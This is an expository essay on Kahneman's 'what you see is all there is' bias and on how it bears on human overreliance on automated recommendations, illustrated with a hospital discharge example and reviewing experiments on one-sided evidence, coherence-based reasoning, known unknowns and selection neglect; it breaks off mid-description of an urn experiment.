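# "What You See Is All There Is" and Trust in Automated Recommendations

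## What the bias is and how it applies to automated advice

"What you see is all there is", or WYSIATI, is the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for the common tendency to judge from the information in view without allowing for relevant information that is absent. He described the idea in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011).

The idea is about human judgment in general, but it is closely relevant to automated advice. Someone who receives an alert, a risk score or a written answer from a computer usually sees little besides the output, and must decide from that how much to rely on it.

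### Kahneman's formulation

The book sorts thinking into two kinds. "System 1" is fast and automatic, as in answering 2 plus 2. "System 2" is slow and takes effort, as in working out 17 times 24. WYSIATI belongs to fast thinking. In Kahneman's account, roughly, a word, a face or a description activates related ideas in memory. Ideas that fit together strengthen one another and the rest drop away, so the person settles on one interpretation without being aware of rejecting others. Kahneman (2011) gives the example of the word "bank" in *The Marvels and the Flaws of Intuitive Thinking*, a talk from shortly before the book came out. Most people take it to mean a place with vaults and money, while people reading about streams and fishing take it to mean a riverbank, and neither group notices that there was a choice.

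People form the most coherent story they can from the available information. Kahneman explains in Winerman's interview *A machine for jumping to conclusions* (2012) that "we use the information we have as if it is the only information."

On Kahneman's account, people's confidence in a conclusion depends mostly on how coherent the story behind it is, and much less on the amount and quality of the evidence. A few facts are easier to fit together than many, so a thin file with no contradictions can leave a reader more confident than a thick file with several. In the talk, Kahneman adds that people can hear that a piece of information is probably unreliable and still draw full conclusions from it, unless they reject it as a lie. By contrast, *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* holds that consumers who know only a few of a product's attributes should judge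 it moderately and with little confidence.

Kahneman's book lists overconfidence, framing effects and the neglect of base rates as consequences of WYSIATI. A framing effect occurs when two equivalent descriptions lead to different choices. More people accept an operation when told it has a 90 percent survival rate than when told it has a 10 percent death rate, although each figure implies the other. The patient sees one figure and does not work out the other.

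Base rates are the background frequencies of things, and the standard illustration is Steve, whom a neighbour describes as shy, tidy and fond of detail. Is he more likely to be a librarian or a farmer? Most people say librarian. Shleifer (2012), in *Psychologists at the Gate*, an economist's review of the book, points out that the United States has about five farmers for every librarian, and that the ratio among men is higher still. The effect of that number is easy to calculate. By Bayes' rule, taking only the two occupations and the five-to-one ratio,

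odds that Steve is a librarian = (1/5) × (how common the description is among librarians ÷ how common it is among farmers).

Suppose the description fits librarians three times as often as it fits farmers. Because there are five farmers for every librarian, the odds that the person is a librarian are 3 to 5, and farmer is still the better guess. Librarian would be the better guess only if the description were more than five times as common among librarians. Shleifer admits that the ratio of farmers to librarians did not occur to him when he first read the question, and that it still does not unless he forces himself to remember it.

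So "see" in Kahneman's phrase covers more than what is on the page. In another of Shleifer's examples, which he credits to Shane Frederick, one group estimates the number of murders in Detroit in a year, and another group estimates the number in Michigan. The Detroit group typically gives the higher figure. Most of the Michigan group presumably know that Detroit is in Michigan, but the fact does not come to mind when they need it. A commentator in *Mind, rationality, and cognition*, an interdisciplinary debate, similarly takes Kahneman to mean that what people apprehend is not literally all there is, but is all that will affect their judgment.

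Slow, careful thinking does not automatically fill in missing information. Shleifer notes that slow thinking (System 2) gets much of its information from fast thinking (System 1), and he asks how it could detect that the information was incomplete. He compares System 2 to an appeals court, which has to accept the facts as the trial court found them. He doubts that people would normally think of the missing facts without a hint.

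The habit can still be useful. Kahneman thinks people need some way of acting on the information they have, and he regards fast thinking as mostly skilled and mostly right. When the available evidence happens to be sufficient, ignoring the rest does no harm.

### A name for a pattern

WYSIATI describes what people do with incomplete evidence. Several different processes could produce that behaviour, so Kahneman's description of it in his talk as a "mechanism" is too strong. A person who ignores a missing fact may never have noticed the gap. Or she may have noticed it and assumed that the fact would agree with everything else, or decided that looking it up would take too long. The difference matters because a reminder would help someone who had overlooked the gap but do very little for someone who thought the search would take too long.

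Kahneman told Winerman that the two systems are "expository fictions", characters in a psychodrama he wrote to make the material easier to follow. Steven Sloman, a cognitive scientist who reviewed the book in American Scientist (*The Battle Between Intuition and Deliberation*, 2012), thought WYSIATI an important concept but complained that the fiction makes it hard to know what Kahneman is saying about the architecture of the mind. Shleifer calls the division an insightful metaphor that nobody has yet turned into a model. *A Neural Network Framework for Cognitive Bias* offers one later explanation, the "Focus Principle", which holds that the brain concentrates on dominant information and fails to register that other information may exist, much as people fail to notice the blind spot in their visual field. The pattern Kahneman describes could be real even if this explanation is wrong.

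The book's reputation has also suffered from its use of priming studies, in which a barely noticed cue is supposed to change people's behavior. Kahneman relied on these studies heavily. He began his talk's account of automatic thinking with one from a British university kitchen, where people paid more into an honesty box for their milk in weeks when a poster of eyes hung above it. He said he could not think of a bigger change in psychology in his lifetime. Many priming results later failed to replicate. One analysis of the studies behind the book's chapter on associative memory gave them a replicability index of 14 out of 100, and Kahneman conceded that he had "placed too much faith in underpowered studies", meaning studies with too few participants to detect such effects reliably.

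The case for WYSIATI rests on other experiments, in which researchers withhold relevant evidence and measure what people conclude. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, for example, participants read one side of a dispute. The economist Benjamin Enke also tested in the laboratory whether people allow for signals they do not see. The failed replications cast more doubt on Kahneman's account of how associations build an interpretation than on the observation that people allow too little for missing information.

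### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Suppose a hospital uses a system that recommends when patients can go home. It recommends discharging a woman after processing her lab results, which look good, but not a nurse's note that she lives alone. A doctor reads the recommendation and has to decide whether to send her home.

The doctor's trust is her belief or attitude that she can depend on the system's advice. Most research on automation uses a similar definition from John Lee and Katrina See (2004), who describe trust as an attitude about whether an automated agent will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) quotes this definition. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire.

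The doctor relies on the system if she acts on its advice and signs the discharge, whatever she thinks of the system. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain why researchers should distinguish reliance from trust. A person may have to rely on a system she trusts little, or may put great trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with her. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of reliance, because a doctor who had already decided to send the patient home agrees with the system without having been influenced by it. In most of the experiments, participants therefore make a judgment, receive the advice and then make a final judgment, so that the experimenters can count how often participants switch.

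Raees and Papangelis define overreliance as accepting incorrect advice. This definition works well in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the right answer. On a ward, it needs to also include accepting advice that the person had good grounds to override. A doctor who read the note and sent the patient home with no plan for care there relied too much on the system, even if the patient was lucky and came to no harm.

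Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. It causes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not signal it, as when a patient's sodium is falling but no alert appears and the doctor does not check. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it, as when the doctor signs the discharge even though the record includes a nurse's note with contrary evidence.

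Automation bias and WYSIATI can overlap, but each can occur without the other. The research that Romeo and Conti review traces automation bias to several sources, including heavy workload, the difficulty of verifying the system's output, prior trust and a general wish to save effort. A doctor may show automation bias even with the note open and no evidence missing from view, if she defers to the system because she thinks it is more accurate than she is. People who judge Steve to be a librarian make the WYSIATI error without any machine. The two overlap when a doctor considers only the recommendation and stops looking for other evidence.

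This overlap makes the experimental literature hard to interpret. Few experiments on automation test WYSIATI by name, and a finding that people follow bad advice does not show that missing evidence was the reason. An experiment tests WYSIATI directly only if the researchers hold the advice constant and vary what is missing, or whether people know that it is missing. Other studies provide indirect evidence, and those that measure only trust are even less direct, because a questionnaire score can change without anyone deciding differently.

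### Three kinds of absent evidence

The doctor in the example may lack evidence for different reasons.

The system had some evidence that it did not show. For example, the patient's sodium might have been slightly low, and the system might have weighed this against nine normal results and still recommended discharge. The doctor would see the recommendation but never learn about the sodium. Showing her only some of the results can be as misleading as showing none. If the screen lists three reassuring results, she might take them to be typical of all ten. Psychologists call this mistake selection neglect, which means treating a filtered set of evidence as if it were a fair sample.

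Some of the other evidence never reached the system. This includes the nurse's note and anything that nobody entered in the record, such as the fact that the neighbour who usually helps the patient is away this month. Displaying more of the system's data would not reveal these facts.

Finally, the user may not have looked up evidence that was available. The nurse's note may be one click away in another part of the record. In that case, the doctor did not search far enough, perhaps partly because the recommendation made the question seem settled.

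The note evidently belongs to both of these last groups, since the system never had it and the doctor could have found it. The groups describe how a fact went missing, and that can happen in more than one way. If the doctor already knows from talking to the patient that the patient lives alone, the fact is no longer missing from the doctor's view. It is then private information, which has predictive value and which the person has but the system does not use. Whether the doctor thinks of it and whether she gives it enough weight against the recommendation are separate questions.

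### Input opacity and process opacity

People often call these systems black boxes, which conflates two kinds of ignorance. Input opacity means that the user does not know which information the system used. In the example, the doctor does not know whether the system used the nursing notes. Process opacity means that the user does not know how the system got from its information to its answer. The doctor may know that the system used ten laboratory values but not how it weighed the low sodium against the other nine.

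Input opacity and process opacity can each exist without the other. A hospital could tell its doctors that the system uses only laboratory values, without explaining how it combines them. This is feature transparency, which removes input opacity but not process opacity. An on-screen explanation might instead show that a normal white cell count was the strongest factor in favour of discharge. The doctor would then know something about the process, but not whether the system had used the notes.

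For WYSIATI, input opacity looks like the more direct concern. A doctor who knows that the patient lives alone, but not what information the system used, cannot tell whether the recommendation already allows for that fact. She may wrongly assume that it does and ignore the fact, or wrongly assume that it does not and count the fact twice. Both mistakes require her to consider whether the system used the fact, and Kahneman's account suggests that she may not. Even a complete list of inputs might not be enough, because she would have to think of living arrangements herself to notice that they were missing.

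Process opacity may be easier to notice than input opacity. Romeo and Conti report that users tend to lose trust in complex systems because they struggle to understand how the systems work, which they call the "black box effect". An unexplained recommendation can make a doctor uneasy in a way that an unmentioned note does not. If so, process opacity could make users cautious where input opacity leaves them confident, and it would be a mistake to expect both to affect reliance in the same direction.

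## How one-sided evidence produces confident judgments

People who hear one side of a dispute usually know that there is another. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) tested whether knowing this is enough to correct people's judgment. The researchers withheld half of the arguments in a set of legal cases, told participants so, and measured their conclusions. The experiments involved no automated system, but they bear closely on WYSIATI because they manipulated missing evidence directly.

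### Predicting a jury from half of the case

The researchers adapted six real cases: two civil, two criminal and two about child custody. In one, David Thornton, a union representative, visits a drugstore to talk to its employees on the shop floor, as the store has always let him do. The manager threatens to have him arrested unless he leaves or sees them in a back room during their breaks. Thornton refuses, and the police handcuff him and briefly hold him in a cell. The charges are dropped, and he sues for false arrest.

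Every participant read a background paragraph with these facts. Thornton's side then argued that the store only wanted to intimidate him and never meant to prosecute. The store's side argued that the union contract gave the manager the right to make his demand.

The first experiment had 137 students. Some acted as jurors, who read both sides of all six cases, voted, and guessed how many of 20 other jurors had voted for the plaintiff. (In the criminal cases "plaintiff" means the prosecution, and in the custody cases it means the mother.) The other students made the same guesses after seeing only the background for two cases, the plaintiff's arguments for two and the defendant's arguments for two. The researchers reminded them at every case that the jurors had seen more than they had.

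Each participant also gave a low and a high estimate, and was supposed to be 90 percent sure that the true number lay between them. Brenner and colleagues treated a narrower range as a sign of greater confidence.

The side each student read was chosen at random, and neither side's arguments added important facts to the background. A student who read Thornton's arguments could have worked out roughly what the store would say. Which side students read should therefore have made little difference to their average guess.

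Students who read only the plaintiff's side guessed, on average, that 12.3 of the 20 jurors had favoured the plaintiff. Those who read only the defendant's side guessed 9.5, and those who read both sides guessed 11.3. The plaintiff's arguments produced higher guesses than the defendant's in all six cases, but the gap ranged from half a juror to almost six. It tended to be widest where both sides had strong arguments, which makes sense because leaving out a weak argument does little harm. Six cases are too few to establish that pattern firmly.

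The effect was larger when the arguments were longer and more vivid. In the third experiment, 203 students watched videos of actors playing the lawyers in the two civil cases, with nearly four minutes of argument for each side. The average guesses were 12.6 for the plaintiff's side alone, 7.7 for the defendant's side alone and 9.9 for both. (The second experiment was a check on the method. It found that voting first did not change the width of jurors' ranges.)

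In the fourth experiment, 149 students read one side of each civil case. Half made their guesses right away, and the gap between those who had read the plaintiff's side and those who had read the defendant's was 7.1 jurors. The other half first rated whether the arguments they had not seen were likely to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had, which reduced the gap to 2.7 jurors.

The ratings help to explain why. The average rating of the unseen side was 2.8 on a five-point scale where 3 meant that the two sides were equally strong, so participants did not think the other side had a poor case. The researchers repeatedly reminded them that it existed, but they apparently gave little thought to what it would say until someone asked. The ratings also count against the explanation that these participants assumed the missing evidence would agree with what they had seen.

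The size of the bias varied widely. The same two civil cases produced an average gap of 3.6 jurors in the first experiment and 7.1 in the fourth, which used students at a different university. Each time, people leaned toward the side they had heard, but no single number describes how far they lean.

### How much confidence and accuracy changed

Brenner and colleagues report that people who saw one side were more confident but generally less accurate than people who saw both. Both claims need some qualification.

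The effect on confidence was small. In the first experiment, the 90 percent ranges were on average 10.4 jurors wide for people who saw one side and 11.1 for people who saw both. This difference was statistically reliable, but it was 0.7 of a juror on a scale from 0 to 20, or about a quarter of the standard deviation. The difference was the same size in the third experiment, where the averages were 7.9 and 8.6. People who saw one side were also still far from certain, since a range of about 10 might run from 7 jurors to 17.

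Surprisingly, students with one side gave slightly narrower ranges than students with both. Both groups had to predict how 20 people would vote, but the students with one side also had to guess at half of the arguments, so their ranges should have been wider.

Practice may explain some of the confidence of students with partial information, because they always saw the one-sided cases after two cases with only background, and their ranges narrowed as they went on. Practice did not narrow everyone's ranges, however, since those of students who read both sides grew wider from case to case.

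Accuracy depended on which side was missing. Students who read only the plaintiff's side missed the true vote by an average of 4.4 jurors in 20, while those who read both sides or only the defendant's side missed it by 3.6. The defendant-only group seems to have been lucky. Students with both sides overestimated the plaintiff's support by almost two jurors on average, and reading only the defendant's arguments lowered guesses by about the same amount, cancelling that error. In the third experiment, people with one side did slightly worse than people with both, but the difference was not statistically significant.

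One-sided evidence can lead people to a good answer if its slant happens to offset a mistake they would have made anyway. This is a reason not to judge a one-sided source by whether its readers were right once.

Most participants also knew that seeing only one side should lower their confidence. In the fourth experiment, the students who had rated the unseen side were asked how confident they would have been with both sets of arguments. Sixty percent said more confident, 15 percent said equally confident and 25 percent said less. The first figure might be lower among people who had not just been prompted to think about the other side. Still, the result suggests that the narrow ranges in the earlier experiments did not come from a belief that half of the evidence is as good as all of it. People can know in general that missing evidence matters and still fail to apply that knowledge to a particular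 case.

### Why a coherent story raises confidence

People who saw only one side of a legal case gave narrower ranges than people who saw both sides. By contrast, Brenner and colleagues discuss a 1965 study by Oskamp in which people became more confident as they received more information, although their accuracy hardly changed. The extra information in that study mostly agreed with what people already had, whereas the second side of each legal case contradicted the first. Together, the two results suggest that confidence depends mainly on whether the available information is consistent, as Kahneman also holds.

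The legal scholar Dan Simon and several psychologists have developed an account of how this might work, called coherence-based reasoning. It treats a decision as a network of connected beliefs, each with a level of activation that corresponds to how strongly the person holds it. As in Kahneman's account of fast thinking, beliefs that fit together strengthen each other, and beliefs that conflict with them weaken, until the network settles on one conclusion. Researchers call this process constraint satisfaction.

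In such a network, the evidence supports a conclusion, and the emerging conclusion changes how strong the evidence seems. Suppose a juror begins to lean toward Thornton. The claim that the store wanted to intimidate him now seems more plausible and the clause in the union contract less important, and both changes push the juror further toward Thornton. By the end, the case looks more one-sided than it did at the start, so the juror feels more confident.

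Simon, Pham and colleagues tested this with another legal dispute in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making* (2001). A software company sues a shareholder for libel after he posts a gloomy message about it online and its share price collapses. Students first gave their opinions on the underlying issues in unrelated settings, such as whether the internet is more like a newspaper or a telephone system. They then read six arguments for each party, and later gave a verdict and rated the arguments again.

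The verdicts split 49 percent to 51 percent, so the case was evidently hard. Yet 93 percent of the students were at least moderately confident that they had reached the best verdict. Their views of the separate arguments had also shifted to support the side they favoured. This shift occurred even when the researchers told students to hold off deciding, and in further experiments where students only had to memorise or understand the case. The wish to justify a decision already made therefore doesn't fully explain the shift.

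A single piece of information can start the process. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, gave 80 students a choice between two jobs. One had a short commute and a private office, but slightly low pay and little holiday. The other had better pay and holiday, but a long commute and a cubicle. The researchers then told the students that one of the jobs was in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial area.

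Most students chose the job in the better location. They also rated the chosen job's good features unrelated to location more highly than they had before hearing about the jobs, and rated those of the rejected job less highly. Their average confidence was above 4 on a scale that ended at 5, although the two jobs were closely balanced apart from location.

This experiment concerned preferences, such as how much a person minds commuting, which can't be wrong in the way a judgment about a patient's sodium can. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* (Simon, Snow and Read, 2004) provides a closer parallel because it examined judgments of factual evidence in a complex legal case. People's evaluations of the evidence again shifted toward the verdict they were reaching. The pattern held when the researchers varied the strength of the evidence and the standard of proof.

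None of these experiments withheld evidence, so they support WYSIATI only indirectly. They show how people become confident from the evidence they have. If the same process applies to the jury predictions, a reader given one side has little conflict to resolve, while a reader given both has to weaken one set of arguments first. But the same experiments show that people given both sides can end up very confident, which may partly explain why the ranges in the jury experiments differed so little.

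The account also covers only how people combine the information they bring to a task. In *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, a recent statement of the theory, its developers Simon and Read (2023) acknowledge that it does not examine where that information comes from. They say people may search for and recall information that fits an emerging conclusion, but leave the subject to future research. Coherence can explain why a reader finds limited evidence convincing, but not why the reader never thought of what was missing.

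### Contrary reasons and known unknowns

If people are confident because their story leaves out conflicting evidence, then adding some should reduce their confidence. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, had already tried this with general-knowledge questions. Participants chose between two answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave the probability that they were right. People are typically overconfident in this task. In earlier studies, when people gave a probability of 0.9, they were right about 75 percent of the time.

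In the first experiment, participants answered one set of questions in the ordinary way. For another set, they first listed every reason they could think of for and against each answer. The probabilities they assigned to their answers then matched their accuracy much more closely, although they remained overconfident about the answers they were most sure of.

The second experiment tested which reasons mattered. After choosing an answer, 200 volunteers wrote one reason that supported it, one that contradicted it, or one of each. Writing a contradicting reason improved the match between confidence and accuracy. Writing a supporting reason had no effect, presumably because people had already thought of one. Writing both did not help significantly, perhaps because the contradicting reason often only qualified the supporting one.

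Participants found it hard to produce contradicting reasons. The researchers excluded 11 of the 66 people in that group because they wrote only or mostly supporting reasons, though the result held when those 11 were included.

In the first experiment, people gave little weight to the other side even when they had written it down. The strength of the first reason they listed for their chosen answer had a correlation of 0.66 with their confidence, while the correlation for the first reason supporting the rejected answer was zero. Having to think of objections seems to have lowered people's confidence in general, but the strength of a particular objection did not affect how sure they were of a particular answer.

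The contrary reasons in these experiments came from the participants' own memories. Koriat and colleagues changed what people brought to mind but withheld no information. When a person lacks evidence that she could not possibly recall, it helps to recognize that something is unknown.

Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2017), in *Known Unknowns*, cite Kahneman's principle by name and argue that neglecting unknowns is a separate cause of overconfidence. An unknown, in their sense, is a fact that a person doesn't have but that would change her confidence if she did. Before the 2003 Iraq war, for example, most American observers did not know why Saddam Hussein was refusing to cooperate with weapons inspectors. He might have been hiding weapons, or he might have wanted his enemies to believe he had some. Noticing this gap should make a person less sure of both views, even though it adds no evidence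 for either.

In the first study, 134 students answered trivia questions and listed their reasons for feeling more or less confident. They later rated how far each reason concerned something known or unknown. Students who listed more unknowns were less confident and less overconfident, even after the researchers controlled for how strongly the known reasons favoured the chosen answer. This is only a correlation, and students who already felt unsure may have been more likely to mention what they did not know.

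The second study was an experiment with 254 participants. One group answered four-option questions and rated their confidence. Another group first wrote two reasons why one of the rejected answers might be right, much as in the 1980 experiments. The last group first wrote two missing pieces of information that would have helped them. For example, someone asked which of four cars has the largest engine might write that she does not know whether one of them is a saloon or an SUV.

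Without a prompt, average confidence was 61.1 percent and accuracy was 37.6 percent, so participants were overconfident by 23.5 points. Listing unknowns lowered confidence to 56.8 percent and overconfidence to 15.5 points. Listing reasons for a rejected answer barely changed confidence, at 61.4 percent, but raised accuracy to 44.2 percent, reducing overconfidence to 17.2 points. People who argued for another answer seem to have sometimes noticed that it was better and switched, while people who listed unknowns seem mainly to have become less sure.

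A third study compared the same 250 people with and without a prompt to list unknowns, on questions drawn at random from a very large set. The prompt reduced overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8. Most of the improvement came on topics where people had been overconfident, such as the calories in food. On those topics, overconfidence fell from 15.3 points to 6.8. The prompt made little difference on topics where people had been well calibrated or too cautious. This is encouraging, because a prompt that made everyone doubt everything would be of limited use. However, the difference between the two kinds of topic fell just short of statistical significance.

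Walters and colleagues describe listing unknowns as more effective than considering the alternative. Their evidence supports this well for confidence, which fell further in the group that listed unknowns. The evidence is less clear for overconfidence, because the two prompts did not differ significantly in either experiment.

The researchers also note that prompting people to look for gaps in their knowledge reveals only some of them. An unknown is retrievable if the person would recognise the gap when prompted, and unretrievable if she does not know that the fact matters. An intelligence analyst may forget to ask whether a country has enriched uranium, but will see why the question matters once it is raised. Someone who has never heard that nuclear weapons require enriched uranium will not list it, even after repeated prompts. In the hospital example, a prompt might lead a doctor to wonder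 who will look after the patient at home, but it would not lead the patient to wonder about her sodium level.

### When nobody says that evidence is missing

The students in the jury experiments knew that they had only half of the case, but people often do not know that they are missing information. Hunter Gehlbach, Carly Robinson and Angus Fletcher studied this situation in *The illusion of information adequacy* (2024), which reports an experiment with 1,261 American adults recruited online.

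Participants read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another or stay separate and hope for rain. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. The other participants read the neutral point and the arguments for only one option, without being told that other arguments existed.

People who read only one side rated the adequacy of their information as highly as the control group did, and they felt equally competent to make the decision. In the control group, 55 percent recommended a merger. Reading only the arguments for merging raised that share by 33 percentage points, and reading only the arguments against lowered it by 32. Each group also expected most other people to agree with them.

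People given only one side were also more confident, averaging 71 on a 100-point scale, compared with 65 in the control group. The researchers had not specified this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than their main results. The difference was in the same direction as in the jury experiments, which used a different measure. An earlier preregistered experiment by the same researchers, on the same kind of decision, produced similar main results.

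The researchers anticipate the objection that their finding is obvious, since participants had no way of knowing that the article left anything out and so had no reason to doubt it. They reply that people are often in the same position outside the laboratory. That is a fair defence of the experiment's realism, but the objection does limit what we can infer about bias from the ratings. Calling an article adequate is not clearly a mistake when nothing in it suggests a gap. The jury experiments provide better evidence of a mistake, because their participants knew about the gap and still allowed too little for it.

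The two designs match different situations a doctor might face. If a discharge recommendation appears with no mention of the nursing notes, she is much like someone reading about the school. If the hospital has told her that the system does not use the notes, she is closer to a student who has read only Thornton's side, and she may not allow for the gap even though she knows about it.

Some of the participants who had read one side then read a second article about the school with the missing arguments. The researchers expected them to stick to their first recommendation, and about two-thirds did. But enough switched that, overall, they favoured merging about as often as the control group. Their average confidence fell from 71 to 67, even though they now had almost twice as much information. The researchers suggest that people were willing to change their minds because the school was fictitious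 and they had no prior opinion about it.

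## Why absent evidence does not come to mind

The students in the jury experiments leaned toward the side they had read, although they knew there was another. They may not have thought about the missing arguments while they were guessing, or they may have thought about them but been unable to tell how far to adjust. A reminder would help only in the first case.

Legal cases are a poor way to separate these explanations, because nobody can calculate how much an unread argument should change a guess. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) used numbers instead, which made it possible to calculate the correct adjustment for the missing evidence.

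### An experiment with a known selection rule

Participants in a laboratory at the University of Bonn had to estimate the average of six numbers drawn by a computer. Each number was equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150. Participants could earn more for closer estimates.

Each participant saw one draw and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. An information source on the computer then showed some of the other five draws. If the participant had guessed "high", it showed every remaining draw above 100, and added draws below 100 only if it would otherwise have shown fewer than three. If the participant had guessed "low", it did the reverse. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

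Suppose the first draw is 130, the participant guesses "high", and the source then shows 110, 150 and 130. Two draws are still hidden. They must be below 100, because the source would have shown them otherwise. Each is equally likely to be 50, 70 or 90, so its expected value is 70. The participant could now make either of two calculations:

average of the visible draws = (130 + 110 + 150 + 130) ÷ 4 = 130

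average of all six draws = (130 + 110 + 150 + 130 + 70 + 70) ÷ 6 = 110

The answer of 110 is the Bayesian estimate, which uses everything the participant knows. The answer of 130 leaves out the hidden draws.

One of Enke's eight tasks had different draws but the same two answers. The 74 people in the main condition gave an average estimate of 119.4. A comparison group of 38 people saw the same draws, plus a 70 or a 130 in place of each hidden one, and gave an average estimate of 109.8. The main group could have worked out the same extra information from the rule. The experiment therefore tests WYSIATI directly, because the groups differed only in how much of the information was on the screen.

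The main group's estimates leaned toward the visible average in all eight tasks, although the difference between the groups was only marginally significant in some of them. This mistake reduced the main group's expected earnings to €6.33, compared with €10.32 for the comparison group.

To compare tasks, Enke measured how far each estimate fell between the two calculations:

estimate = (1 − χ) × Bayesian estimate + χ × average of the visible draws + random error

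The neglect parameter, χ (chi), is 0 for someone who fully accounts for the hidden draws and 1 for someone who ignores them. In the example, an estimate of 125 would give a χ of (125 − 110) ÷ (130 − 110), or 0.75. The average χ in the main condition was about 0.5.

An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone corrects halfway, or that half correct fully and half not at all. To tell these apart, Enke found the value of χ that fitted the most estimates for each person. Across the main condition and two variants of it, this value was 0 or 1 for 60 percent of people. Among those whose estimates followed a stable pattern, the figure was 87 percent, so very few people consistently made a partial correction.

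This split suggests that the hidden draws either occurred to people or did not. If people had generally thought of them but adjusted too little, more estimates should have fallen in between. But the split is less clean than the 87 percent suggests. Enke counted a pattern as stable if three of a person's eight estimates fitted it, and only 53 percent of participants met even that standard. How much the others neglected the hidden draws varied from task to task. "Exactly rational or exactly neglectful" therefore describes a little under half of the participants.

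### Forgetting the hidden draws or failing to correct for them

Most participants could do the arithmetic needed to estimate a hidden draw when asked. Enke separately asked some of them to estimate the average of ten hypothetical draws that were all above 100. Almost 80 percent gave the right answer, 130, and they did about as well with draws below 100. Three further experiments tested whether participants failed to think of the hidden draws in the first place.

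One version of the experiment removed the selection. Participants now had to estimate the average of eight draws, and they saw four of them, picked at random. Each hidden draw had an expected value of 100, so if the visible draws averaged 130, the best estimate was 115, halfway between 130 and 100.

This version matters because participants in the main experiment could have been making a different mistake. They might have remembered the two hidden draws but overlooked that the source had withheld them for being low, and so valued them at 100 each. In the worked example, this mistake gives an answer of 120, which was also the median answer in the task with the same benchmarks. Someone making this mistake would answer correctly when the source picks draws at random. Yet people again clustered at full neglect and no neglect, and the distribution was statistically indistinguishable from that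 in the main condition. Evidently, many participants were leaving the hidden draws out altogether.

Another experiment varied the difficulty of the sums while keeping the hidden draws equally easy to work out. In the simple version, half of the possible draws were 70 and half were 130. In the complex version, half were still 70, but the others were 104, 114, 128, 136, 148 and 150. In both versions, any draw hidden after a guess of "high" had to be a 70. In one task, participants in the simple version saw 130 four times, while those in the complex version saw 150, 104, 148 and 114. A third version used the complex values but averaged only two draws, so participants saw only the 150 in the same task.

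Neglect was roughly 0.2 to 0.3 higher in the complex version than in either of the easier ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median participant in each easier version showed no neglect. People in the complex version also took longer, so they were not simply putting in less effort. Enke concludes that working on the visible numbers distracted them from asking what was missing.

That interpretation is reasonable, but someone already struggling to add 150, 104, 148 and 114 may instead notice the gap and decide not to take the extra step of including two 70s. The experiment held constant how hard it was to know what was hidden, but not how hard the whole calculation was.

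The last experiment added a hint to the instructions and the screen that told participants to also pay attention to the draws the source did not show. The hint contained no new information, but average neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.30 and median neglect from 0.50 to 0.10. Enke describes this as a reduction of about half.

A one-line reminder should not help much if people are already thinking about the hidden draws but cannot correct for them, so the size of its effect is good evidence that many people had not been thinking of them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the reminder also signals that the hidden draws are important, which might persuade someone who had noticed them and decided they could be ignored. Some neglect remained even with the reminder, so Enke accepts that some participants probably did find the logic of selection difficult.

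Feedback was less useful than the hint. In one variant, participants first completed six similar tasks and, after every two, learned the true number and their hypothetical earnings. They then showed no less neglect than people who had received no feedback. Learning that an estimate was too high evidently did not help them work out why.

Overall, the results favour the explanation that missing evidence does not come to mind even for people who have just passed a test on the selection rule.

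### Missing causes, missing features and missing attributes

Enke's participants knew how many draws were hidden and what they were worth. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to work out for themselves what is missing, and older research suggests they do this badly.

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The diagram was a fault tree, a branching list that engineers use to analyse how a system could fail. The full version had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine trouble and vandalism, plus one for "all other problems". People who saw it attributed about 8 percent of failures to that last branch.

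Other people saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition or vandalism. Those causes belonged under "all other problems", which should have raised its share to about 47 percent, but people gave it an average of 14 percent. Experienced mechanics also allowed too little for the missing branches, although they knew that ignitions fail.

This experiment manipulated missing evidence directly, but it shows less clearly than Enke's what people were thinking. Some may have remembered the ignition but counted it under a neighbouring branch, such as the battery, and so given a low figure for "all other problems" even with the missing cause in mind.

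Animals and people often find it harder to learn from something absent than from something present. Pigeons readily learn to peck at a display when a particular mark on it signals food, but they have much more trouble when food comes only if the mark is missing. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect, and Newman, Wolff and Hearst reported it in human adults in 1980. Their participants had to discover what distinguished one set of patterns from another, and found this much easier when the clue was something present. Nobody had withheld information from them, since they could have noticed that a symbol was missing. The effect therefore supports WYSIATI only indirectly, by suggesting that absences attract less attention than things that are present.

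Consumer researchers, notably Frank Kardes and David Sanbonmatsu, use the term "omission neglect" for insensitivity to missing information about a product. A shopper who reads three good things about a camera may form a strong opinion of it without noticing that the description leaves out the battery life. In their research, people tend to form more moderate opinions when they know the type of product well or when something exposes the gap, such as a fuller description of a second product. This fits the idea that people had not thought of the missing attribute. But shoppers sometimes notice a gap and fill it by inference, for instance by assuming that a camera with a good lens will have a good battery, and they may still end up too confident.

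### When people do not know the selection rule

Everyone in Enke's experiment knew the precise rule that the source followed. In *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022) varied how much people knew about the rule. Their results complicate the conclusion that missing evidence simply fails to come to mind.

Each of the 186 participants had a virtual urn of 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red and the rest blue. The three possibilities were equally likely. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls, replacing each one before the next draw. It showed the participant every red ball it drew, but each blue ball it drew had only a 10 percent chance of being shown. The participant then guessed how many red balls the urn held. If a round produced two red balls and three blue ones, the participant would usually see only the two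 red balls.

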